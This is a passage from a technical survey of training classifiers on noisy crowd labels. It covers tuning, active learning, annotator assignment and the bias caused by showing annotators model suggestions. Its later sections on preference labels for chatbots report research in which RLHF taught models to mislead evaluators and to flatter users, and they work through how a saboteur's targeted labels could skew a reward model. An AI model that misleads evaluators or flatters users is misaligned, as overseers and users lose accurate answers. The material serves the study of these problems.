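Every training method has settings, such as the number of passes through the data and the strength of a penalty. Researchers often keep the defaults or choose the settings that score best on correctly labelled items, but a team with only crowd labels doesn't have such items. None of the 15 earlier studies listed in *crowd-hpo* chose settings with noisy labels alone.

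The choice of settings can change which method ranks first. On a set of news articles, the crowd layer came first with default settings and fifth after tuning on correct labels, while another method rose from ninth to first. The *dopanim* results therefore need some caution. *dopanim* used the general settings that worked best for training on correct labels, and *crowd-hpo* later found that settings chosen this way did consistently poorly. Better settings might have improved the crowd layer's 75.2%.

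Herde and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and judged them on held-out crowd labels in several ways:

- comparing the classifier's predictions with the majority vote;
- comparing them with a vote weighted by the annotators' estimated accuracy;
- passing the predictions through each annotator's matrix and comparing the result with that annotator's label;
- ranking the combinations by each of these measures and choosing the one with the best average rank.

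All of these beat the default settings. The average rank was robust and came fairly close to tuning on correct labels. Plain majority voting was somewhat worse but still much better than not tuning.

This works because random errors don't, on average, change how the classifiers rank. Errors that the annotators share can change the ranking. If the held-out labels come from people who don't know the slang, the settings that reproduce their mistakes score best. A team also can't use the third measure to find out which of the four explanations in the earlier table its classifier has learned, because all four predict the annotators' labels equally well.

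### Testing on labels that contain errors

The same problem is more serious in the final test, which determines whether the classifier goes into use. If annotators who don't know the slang also label the test set, a classifier that misses the coded insults can score higher than one that catches them.

Even official labels can be disputable. In CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers often chose "man". The 40% error rate that Wei and colleagues report for CIFAR-100 therefore includes some reasonable answers.

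A team with few correct labels should use them for testing first. To compare two classifiers, it needs correct labels only for the items on which they differ. Suppose two classifiers give different answers to 200 of 4,000 test messages, and an expert who doesn't know which classifier gave which answer agrees with the first on 130 and the second on 70. The first classifier is then right on 60 more messages, so its accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher, and the expert has labelled only 5% of the test set. To estimate how accurate either classifier is, the expert also has to label a random sample of the other 3,800 messages.

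### When an annotator's errors don't follow a fixed pattern

Most joint methods give each annotator one confusion matrix for all items, although the CIFAR-10N experiments show that real errors depend on the image. A network can instead predict a separate matrix for each combination of annotator and item, but this makes it even harder to tell annotators' errors from the classifier's, since the matrices can then fit almost any label. Herde and colleagues found in the dopanim tests that these methods were not consistently better than those with one matrix per annotator, probably because they are harder to train.

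As a compromise, COINNet assumes that a fixed matrix describes each annotator on most items and treats a few items as exceptions. In their review, Ibrahim and colleagues report that it reached 93.7% on a set of 15 ImageNet classes, compared with 80.5% for GeoCrowdNet and 61.4% for the crowd layer. On the LabelMe scenes it was only 0.4 points ahead of GeoCrowdNet. Two of the team helped to develop both COINNet and GeoCrowdNet, but COINNet also ranked well in *crowd-hpo*, which comes from a different group.

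Fixed matrices also can't represent changes in an annotator's accuracy over time. If gold items show that someone gets worse every afternoon, the team can treat that person's morning and afternoon labels as coming from two annotators. This needs no new software, but it halves the number of labels for each matrix.

### Choosing a method

The number of labels per item matters most, followed by the number per annotator. The table gives a sensible first choice for each combination. "Many" means that most annotators have labelled at least several dozen items of each class, though this is a rough judgement and not a tested threshold.

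| Labels per item | Labels per annotator | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| One | Many | Joint training with regularised matrices |
| One | Few | A noise-tolerant method that ignores who gave each label |
| Several, with frequent disagreement | Many | Joint training with regularised matrices |
| Several, with frequent disagreement | Few | Aggregation with one accuracy per annotator, compared with regularised joint training |
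| Several, with majority votes nearly always right | Many or few | Aggregation, then ordinary training |

In the first and third cases, GeoCrowdNet and annot-mix have the best results on real labels. The plain crowd layer is easy to add to a network but too unstable to be the only method a team tries.

The team's decision should depend more on how many correct labels it has than on the table. If it has none, it should choose settings by average rank on held-out crowd labels, and have an expert label at least the items on which the candidate classifiers differ. If it has 100 or so more than it needs for testing, it should finish by training the classifier on those extra labels, whichever method it chose, because this can improve the classifier more than changing the method would. The team should always train a classifier on majority votes as well, which takes little extra work, and use that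 classifier if joint training doesn't beat it on correctly labelled items.

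## Choosing the next item, the next annotator and what the annotator sees

In active learning, the classifier's predictions determine which items people label next. With several imperfect annotators, a team must also decide who labels each item and whether to show that person the classifier's prediction.

### Why the hardest items get the worst labels

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest form of active learning, sends the annotator the item whose label the classifier predicts with the least confidence. Herde and colleagues point out that traditional methods assume a single annotator who is always available, always right and charges the same for every label.

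Uncertainty sampling can choose the less useful item when annotators make mistakes, because wording that confuses a classifier often confuses people too. For example, a classifier might give one message a 50% probability of being abusive and another 70%, so its risk of error is 50% on the first and 30% on the second. A perfect annotator would remove either risk entirely, so it would be better to ask about the first message, as uncertainty sampling does. But if the annotator is right 60% of the time on the first message and 90% of the time on the second, asking about the first cuts the risk of error from 50% to 40%, while asking about the second cuts it from 30% to 10%, which is twice the gain.

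Traditional active learning then makes the problem worse by treating the answer as correct. It moves the item from the unlabelled pool to the labelled one and never has it labelled again, so four in ten of these labels stay wrong. Because the items lie close to the boundary between the classes, the wrong labels can easily shift it, and the next round selects items around the misplaced boundary.

Some items that a classifier is uncertain about are easy for people. A classifier may be uncertain about a slang word only because the word was rare in its training data, while any speaker of the slang knows what it means. Active learning still works well on such items. A team can check whether its uncertain items are also hard for annotators by comparing annotators' scores on gold items that the classifier labels with high confidence and with low confidence.

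### A new item or a second opinion

With 3,000 labels from people who are 70% accurate on a two-class task, a team can label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. It can also ask two people about each item and, if they disagree, ask more people until one answer leads by two votes, which takes about 3.4 labels per item on average.

By the standard bound from the first section, n labels with random errors at rate p are worth roughly n(1 − 2p)² correct ones.

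| Use of 3,000 labels | Items | Labels right | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per item | 3,000 | 70% | 480 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 78% | 323 |
| Until one answer leads by two | 870 | 84% | 414 |

Cleaner labels do worse here because collecting three labels per item leaves the team with only a third as many items. The table assumes that items cost nothing, but a medical scan or a carefully prepared product record can cost far more than a label. If preparing an item costs as much as three labels, the money for 3,000 items with one label each would buy 2,000 items with three each. Those 2,000 items are worth about 645 correct labels, which makes three labels per item the better plan. The two plans break even when preparing an item costs about as much as labeling it once.

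In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) tested this choice by training decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated label errors. When an item cost as much as three labels and annotators were 60% accurate, five labels per item beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. It helped to train on a weighted copy of the item for each answer it had received, which preserves the split in the vote. When annotators were 80% accurate, a plain majority vote did just as well as the weighted copies.

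Relabelling was sometimes better even when new items were free. On a mushroom dataset with annotators who were 60% accurate, adding labels to the same 100 items worked better than labelling new ones. With 50 items and 80% accuracy, new items were better. According to the bound, new items should have been better in both cases. This mismatch may arise because the bound applies to a learner that finds the best fit within a fixed family of classifiers, whereas a decision tree can keep adding branches to fit individual wrong labels.

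The number of labels each item needs can depend on the training method. In the *dopanim* tests from the previous section, one joint method with a single label per image nearly matched majority voting with five. On the other hand, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) note in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* that outsourcing has made labels so cheap that preparing items can cost more than labeling them, which favors collecting several labels per item.

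Labelling a new item is usually better than relabelling an old one when new items are cheap, annotators are fairly accurate and the classifier is still improving quickly. A second label makes sense for expensive items, for test items, and when no unlabelled items remain. A team also needs annotators to label some of the same items so that it can compare their work. None of this helps when the annotators share a gap in knowledge.

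### Which items deserve another label

Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling the items with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than relabelling every item in rotation. When annotators are only 60% accurate, a vote of 600 to 400 is still fairly evenly split, although the answer is practically certain, so the rule keeps selecting such items. It also skips items with unanimous votes, even though three matching labels from these annotators are wrong 23% of the time if the classes are equally common.

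Their better measure takes the number of votes into account. It first treats every long-run share of positive labels as equally likely, then uses the votes to calculate the probability that the true share lies on the other side of one half from the current majority. That probability is 31% for a vote of 2 to 1, 6% for 3 to 0, and about 2% for 60 to 40.

The classifier's confidence can also help in choosing items, since another label will probably add little if the classifier is already confident about an item. Sheng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing items for extra labels, starting with three labels on each item from annotators who were 60% accurate. These are the classifiers' accuracies, averaged over the labelling process and the 12 datasets.

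| Where the extra labels go | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every item in rotation | 73.7% |
| Items with the most doubtful votes | 76.4% |
| Items on which the classifier is least sure | 78.8% |
| Items that score highly on both measures combined | 79.5% |

The combined measure beat rotation on every dataset. Using the classifier's uncertainty alone did slightly worse than rotation on two datasets, because it can select items for more labelling when their existing votes already make the label clear.

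All the simulated annotators were equally accurate on every item, which makes relabelling look better than it may be in practice. If people are guessing on an item, the vote can stay uncertain however many of them answer. A cap of perhaps five or seven labels per item prevents a few such items from using up the budget. The survey by Herde and colleagues describes one system that then passes the item to experts, who see only the items that novices couldn't settle.

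### Choosing the item and the annotator together

Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, dropped the assumption of a single perfect annotator. Their annotators can be wrong, can fail to answer and can charge different prices. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, give a general version of the rule for choosing among them:

score = (chance of an answer) × (chance it is right) × (value of the label) / cost

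The value is higher for an item the classifier is unsure about, and higher still if there are many similar uncertain items, because one label then informs the classifier about all of them. A message that resembles no others scores low. The rule also assumes that the team pays for the request even if no answer comes.

Suppose the next item is a coded insult, and the available annotators are an expert, a novice and a slang specialist who has been working all day. The label's value is the same whoever provides it, so the table sets it to 1. The last column replaces p, the chance that the annotator is right, with (2p − 1)², which was used above to convert noisy labels into correct ones.

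| Annotator | Answers | Right | Price | Proactive score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 95% | $1.00 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Novice | 100% | 55% | $0.10 | 5.50 | 0.10 |
| Specialist, tired | 90% | 75% | $0.40 | 1.69 | 0.56 |
| Specialist, rested | 90% | 90% | $0.40 | 2.03 | 1.44 |

The original score ranks the novice first, even though the novice is barely more accurate than a coin toss, because it gives credit for the half of the answers that guessing would get right on a two-class task. With the adjusted score, the expert is the best choice this evening, but waiting until the specialist has slept scores more than twice as high. The specialist's drop in accuracy from 90% to 75% is steeper than most studies of a working day have found. If the specialist were still at least 77% accurate tonight, asking them now would be better than asking the expert.

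The ranking changes again for an ordinary message, which the novice labels correctly 85% of the time, for an adjusted score of 4.9. The expert scores only 1.3 on the coded insult, even if that message is worth twice as much to the classifier. A system that compares all pairs of messages and annotators at once, which Herde and colleagues call joint selection, would pick the ordinary message and the novice. Sequential selection would pick the coded insult first, because of its value, and then look for somebody to label it.

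Joint selection avoids asking questions that nobody can answer well, but it needs more computing, and a bad estimate of someone's accuracy distorts the choice of item as well as the choice of annotator. The team also has to recalculate the values after each batch, or the system will keep buying cheap labels for ordinary messages that the classifier already classifies well.

Prices are often less certain than in the table. When a team pays by the hour, a label's cost depends on how long it takes. Studies in the survey found that annotation time varied widely between people and between items, and usually fell as people got used to the task. Systems that label documents can estimate annotation time fairly well from features such as word count. Dividing value by cost is also crude if the two aren't on the same scale. One strategy in the survey avoids this by expressing a label's value in money,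 as the expected reduction in the cost of the classifier's mistakes.

The score accounts for only the next label. Wray and Zilberstein instead plan a whole sequence of requests, tracking how many of the labels collected so far are probably correct and whether the last request got a reply. Their planner can learn, for example, not to ask a reluctant annotator again right after getting no reply. It matched or beat the original algorithms in five scenarios, each tested on two datasets.

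A cheap annotator can also reduce the number of expert labels needed, even if they are unreliable on some items. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* trains a second classifier to predict where the cheap annotator would disagree with the expert, and needs the expert mainly for those items. The reduction depends on the cheap annotator and the expert agreeing on a steady share of the items near the decision boundary. In the slang example, a novice who misses every coded insult saves the expert no work on those messages, but can still label other kinds of borderline messages in the expert's place.

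### Annotators nobody has measured yet

All these scores depend on an estimate of each annotator's accuracy, but a new annotator has no record from which to estimate it. If the team always asks the annotator with the best record, it may never discover that a newcomer is more accurate.

Wray and Zilberstein set aside part of the budget to estimate how well annotators will do on different kinds of item. They group similar items into clusters, ask the annotators about items near the centre of each cluster, and use the results to estimate how they will do on nearby items. This covers different kinds of item with few questions. But it also assumes that an annotator who doesn't answer one question won't answer similar ones. Wray and Zilberstein call this a strong assumption, and it may be wrong if the annotator was just away at the time.

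*Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* treats estimating annotators' accuracy and collecting useful labels as a single problem. One simple way to do both is to give each item to the annotator whose confidence interval for accuracy has the highest upper limit. An experienced annotator with 180 correct gold answers out of 200 has a 95% interval of 85% to 93%. A newcomer with three out of four has an interval of 30% to 95%, so the newcomer gets the next item. If the newcomer reaches 15 out of 20, their interval narrows to between 53% and 89%, and the experienced annotator is chosen again.

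Some strategies in the survey try out different annotators for a while and then settle on a fixed group of the best ones. This saves effort but leaves no way to notice when a chosen annotator tires or a rejected one improves. Other strategies continue to choose an annotator at random now and then.

Assignment also distorts measurements of annotators' accuracy. If the expert gets all the coded insults and labels 80% of them correctly, while the novice gets easy messages and labels 85% correctly, the novice looks more accurate. The team should give everyone some gold items from the same mixture and compare people only on those. It may not need to estimate each person's accuracy on every item. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* distinguishes matching people to single questions from matching them to types of task, and a rough estimate for each type takes far fewer gold items.

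### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

Diana Mortágua's master's thesis, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, presents a recommender system that ranks the available annotators for each item that active learning selects. The ranking uses the annotators' past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, along with information about the item. Mortágua tested it on five datasets, covering wine quality, breast cancer, survival on the *Titanic*, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

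The system reduced labelling errors and the classifier's uncertainty during training, compared with selection that ignored mood and fatigue. The classifier's accuracy improved less. However, the annotators were simulated. Their moods rose and fell over the day according to whether they were morning or evening types, and fatigue lowered their performance by an assumed 2% or 4%.

The experiment therefore tests whether the assignment rule can exploit such differences if they exist, and provides no evidence about how much real people tire. With a penalty this small, the rule should matter mostly when annotators are similarly accurate when fresh. An annotator who is 90% accurate when fresh and loses four percentage points is still a better choice than a fresh colleague at 80%. Measured effects of fatigue range from none to large, so the gain from such a system could vary as widely.

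A real system would also have to find out how people feel. Asking them works badly if annotators lose paid work by admitting they are tired. Time since the last break is easier to record. If that time doesn't predict a person's errors, the simpler rule based on past accuracy is probably enough.

### Showing annotators the model's guess

Many labelling tools fill in the classifier's prediction and ask an annotator to confirm or correct it. This can save time and money, but its effect on accuracy depends on how often the prediction is right and how annotators respond when it is wrong.

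Suppose an annotator working alone labels 85% of items correctly on a two-class task. When shown suggested labels, they wrongly reject 5% of the correct ones and catch 40% of the wrong ones. If 90% of the suggestions are right, the final labels are 89.5% correct (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4). If only 75% are right, accuracy falls to 81%. The suggestions improve on the annotator's own accuracy only if more than about 82% of them are right.

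Active learning makes this harder because it selects the items the classifier is least sure about. In a two-class task, a well-calibrated prediction of 50% is right half the time, and the same annotator would then label only 67.5% of items correctly. Teams that use uncertainty sampling should hide the suggestions on the items it selects.

Suggestions can also help an individual annotator but make a group's majority vote less accurate. Three people working alone at 85% accuracy, with independent mistakes, reach 93.9% by majority vote. If all three see the same suggestions, 90% of which are right, they reach only 92.9%, because their mistakes cluster on the same items.

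*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger of two recent experiments on how people treat suggestions. The researchers asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value that was attributed to an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The experiment varied three things at random: whether people who rejected a value had to enter the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus.

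Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. When people had to correct the suggestions they rejected, they accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the gap disappeared in a regression that allowed for differences between participants. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

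Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Detection depended far more on the kind of error. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that didn't meet the definitions in the instructions. Checking whether a number appears in a table is easy, but applying the definitions required some understanding of emissions accounting.

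Fewer than half of the participants had taken a survey on their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier. Among them, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so the test favoured sceptics, and anyone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could lower accuracy.

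*Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) studied a more subjective task, judging how engaged students looked in short videos. A model gave each video an engagement percentage, which participants could accept or adjust. In one scenario, 33 people saw the model's real predictions and mostly agreed with them. In another, 29 people saw each prediction x replaced by 100 − x, so that 80% became 20%, and mostly disagreed. In the third, 29 people saw real predictions after hearing that the model had performed badly in the past, and their answers were divided between agreement and disagreement.

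The warning alone changed people's adjustments by about 0.55 standard deviations compared with the first scenario, against 0.73 for the reversed predictions. This suggests that reputation can matter nearly as much as quality. But the scenarios used different kinds of questions, and mostly the same people took part in all three, so some may have become suspicious after seeing the reversed predictions. Subramanya and colleagues also measured agreement, not accuracy, so the extra adjustments may have made the labels better or worse.

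Neither experiment had a group that worked without suggestions, so neither can show whether suggestions improve labels. A team can find out for its own task by giving suggestions to a random half of its annotators and comparing the two halves' accuracy on gold items.

### How accepted mistakes return to the model

Accepted suggestions become training labels for the next version of the model that made them. Suppose annotators would label 70% of coded insults "abusive" if they saw no suggestions. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag coded insults. But if the current classifier suggests "acceptable" for all of them and annotators accept 60% of these suggestions, only 40% of the insults get the label "abusive". The next classifier then also predicts "acceptable" and suggests it to the next annotator.

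In this simple case, the loop corrects a mistake if people catch more than half of the wrong suggestions, and otherwise preserves it. The 31% catch rate for figures that broke the definitions is well below half, although it comes from only a few tables. Beck and colleagues warn that accepted errors could become embedded in later models, but they didn't train a model on the labels from their experiment. How fast such errors build up in real projects is unknown.

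Uncertainty sampling may not correct the classifier's mistakes, because it stops selecting items once the classifier is confident about them, even if it is wrong. A team therefore needs a random sample that people label without seeing any suggestion, and it should label its test items the same way. It should also record which suggestion each annotator saw. If annotators flag 70% of coded insults without suggestions but 40% with them, the team knows that the suggestions are making annotators miss these insults and can switch suggestions off for that kind of message.

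## Preference labels for language models, where no answer key exists

Companies that train chatbots ask annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better. These preference labels rarely have an answer key, because one careful annotator may prefer a short reply and another a thorough one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the finished chatbot's performance doesn't reveal who labelled well either, because training mixes each person's labels with labels from many other people and AI models.

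### How the labels train the model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a team first uses the preference labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The reward model is a classifier of pairs, and its two classes are "A is better" and "B is better". Most teams use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

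Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Only their difference matters, and it equals the log-odds that an annotator chooses A. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance and a difference of 1.39 means 80%.

The team then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were all trained in broadly this way, using large numbers of crowdsourced labels.

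### Carelessness shrinks a difference and bias shifts it

Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless annotator as someone who judges a share η of pairs properly and tosses a coin for the rest. If careful people choose A with probability p, this annotator chooses A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2

The result always lies between p and one half, so coin tosses pull the estimated difference towards zero without changing its sign. A bias that annotators share, however, can create a difference where there was none.

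| Situation | A chosen | Estimated score difference |
|---|---|---|
| A much better, all labels careful | 99% | 4.60 |
| A much better, 30% coin tosses | 84% | 1.68 |
| A somewhat better, all labels careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| A somewhat better, 30% coin tosses | 71% | 0.90 |
| Equally good, with or without coin tosses | 50% | 0 |
| Equally good, shared bias of three points towards A | 53% | 0.12 |

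Labels chosen by coin toss shrink large differences in reward the most. With careful labels, the much better answer's lead is 3.3 times the somewhat better answer's lead, but when 30% of labels are coin tosses, it is only 1.9 times as large. The reward model may then treat a dangerous answer as only a little worse than a safe one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), also considers a milder model of low effort, which multiplies every difference by the same number between 0 and 1 and so leaves their ratios unchanged.

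The last row comes from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which also traces how the bias affects training. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by exp(d/λ), where d is the shift in the score difference and λ is the strength of the penalty. With d = 0.12 and λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. Collecting more labels averages out the random ones but does not remove the bias, which is only measured more precisely.

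### Answers that annotators can't check

An annotator who can't tell whether a long technical answer is correct has to judge how convincing it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effects of training models on such judgements. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

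Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
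| Reading, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators usually thought of. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not reduced their effort. On the reading task, they earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, but the higher pay did not make up for what they couldn't check in three minutes.

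These models were far smaller than today's leading chatbots, and the programming reward was built to imitate people's habits, not learned from their labels. The experiment shows that the problem can arise in ordinary training, but not how severe it is in current systems. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. A team can do the same for programs or sums by using thorough automatic tests, and reserve its experts for answers that no program can check.

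More recent work looks at sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. An annotator may prefer an agreeable answer out of politeness, or because they lack expertise and share the user's false belief.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. The result depends only on pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, and specifically on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's preferences and this average is positive, the reward model scores agreement higher, and light training makes the language model agree more often.

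A reward model can favour correction overall even when most annotators prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is then slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction overall.

To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

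This experiment scored reward models, so the link to people's labels rests on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. That work found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They didn't test this, but having someone else label the pairs is an easy precaution.

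### Strain and mood

Ordinary tiredness probably has mostly the same effect as the coin tosses, unless tired annotators fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that psychological strain has a more systematic effect, in which people who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and chatbots learn this style from them. The strain could come from the preference task itself, if prompts describe abuse or self-harm, or from moderation work that the same people do for the same contractor.

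They assume that people make a share f of the labels under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The average preference therefore moves by f × δ. If a fifth of the labels are affected and the shift is 15 points, the average moves by three points, which produces the 0.12 in the table above.

Shared working conditions also make annotators' answers less independent. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. This makes an estimate of the bias much less precise than the number of annotators suggests, though it doesn't increase the bias itself.

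The algebra is sound, but it would apply equally to any other shared bias, and f, δ and the correlation are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift in preference annotators. They cite evidence that content moderators and safety labellers work under conditions that cause psychological strain. Their proposed pilot study would measure comforting language in three versions of one chatbot, but they acknowledge that it couldn't show whether annotators' strain was the cause, since a company might simply have wanted a warmer chatbot.

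If the hypothesis is right, annotators should increasingly favour validating answers as their exposure to distressing material grows, which companies could test with their own records. Comparing early and late labels isn't enough, because the prompts may have changed too. A company could instead randomise the order of work it already needs done, so that some annotators compare a set of answers before the distressing items and others compare the same set afterwards. If the two groups choose alike, short-term exposure at least is not the problem. Until someone runs such a test, the case for limiting exposure rests on the annotators' welfare.

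### Corrupted preference labels

Sabotage is harder to recognise in preference labels than in labels that can be checked against an answer key, because an unusual choice may be an honest opinion. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. Some of that noise may be legitimate disagreement, and the figure doesn't show how much is deliberate.

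An annotator who reverses every choice does twice the damage of one who chooses at random. Reversing 10% of the labels changes the preference rates in the reward model's training data as much as randomising 20% of them. An adversary who targets one subject can do more damage with fewer labels. Suppose an adversary supplies 10% of the labels on pairs that mention a certain company and always picks the answer that flatters it. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, the flattering one wins 55% of the time and gains a score advantage of 0.20. If such pairs make up 1% of the data, the adversary has supplied only one label in a thousand.

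Liu, Wang and colleagues list several defences that work during training. A team can filter out suspect labels, or use a loss function that limits the influence of labels to which the model gives a very low probability. Label smoothing treats each choice as less than certain, so the model is trained towards a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. These methods suit scattered errors better than a consistent bias on one subject, because a model that has learned the bias may not give the biased labels a low probability, and smoothing doesn't change which answer is favoured.

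Another approach, which Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute to Hao and Duan, deals with annotators who exaggerate their preferences to sway the result. The company learns over repeated rounds which annotators report most accurately. The workload limits, random assignment and trusted checks of sensitive subjects described earlier still apply to targeted sabotage.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

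Some annotators may have no preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or made them up on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In the preference dataset PRISM, one annotator saw the same greeting and polite reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, an annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

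The researchers counted an annotator as inconsistent when two ratings of very similar material differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, they found inconsistency in 36% of 673 comparisons, though these came from only seven pairs of prompts. For PRISM, they report it in 20% of 683 comparisons in the main analysis but about 55% of nearly 44,000 in a robustness check, so the true extent is unclear.

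They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and the answer were identical. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, as with the greeting, and that in 14 the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. For instance, an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and unhelpful the next. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, not to preference labels in general.

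Scores out of 100 also make pairwise labels look less reliable than they are. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still choose it over a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer rest on stable preferences. They are concerned about contested value judgements, which matter a great deal for chatbot safety.

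### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale, though both figures need qualification.

The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

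The paper's appendix doesn't show where the 18.6% comes from. It describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts were evidently so close that almost any change in the pool would change them. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many, and only changes beyond that number would be due to consistency.

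The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It compares the spread of an annotator's ratings of all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of a random selection of the same person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has a wide spread, while one who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm has none. The filter would keep the second annotator and might remove the first, who read the prompts more carefully.

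This could also partly explain the direction of the effect. Less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so removing them raises the average harm rating. They may have been answering carelessly, or they may have thought that context makes many alarming prompts acceptable, which is a minority view that a company might want to keep in its data.

Demographic traits, political views and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove an entire social group. It could still remove people who share an opinion but not a background. In the same analysis, inconsistency varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, which is a reason not to remove annotators entirely. Someone may have firm views on privacy but none on financial advice.

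A fairer filter would compare each annotator's answers to exact repeats of the same pair. An annotator who twice gives the same unpopular answer probably means it, as the annotators who reviewed their own labels in Chew and colleagues' study mostly did. One who gives opposite answers to the same pair provides little information about it, whatever the majority thinks. The team can give less weight to that person's labels on that theme and keep the rest. It should also let annotators answer "no preference". Nobody has yet shown that either kind of filtering produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave that question open.

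### Checking annotators against themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues also recommend using repeats to monitor effort, because comparing annotators with an expert works badly when preferences differ. Suppose careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and the expert's choices follow the same odds. A careful annotator would then agree with the expert on only 58% of pairs, while someone tossing a coin would agree on 50%.

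With repeated pairs, the chance that the two labels match is

(1 + η(1 − δ))/2

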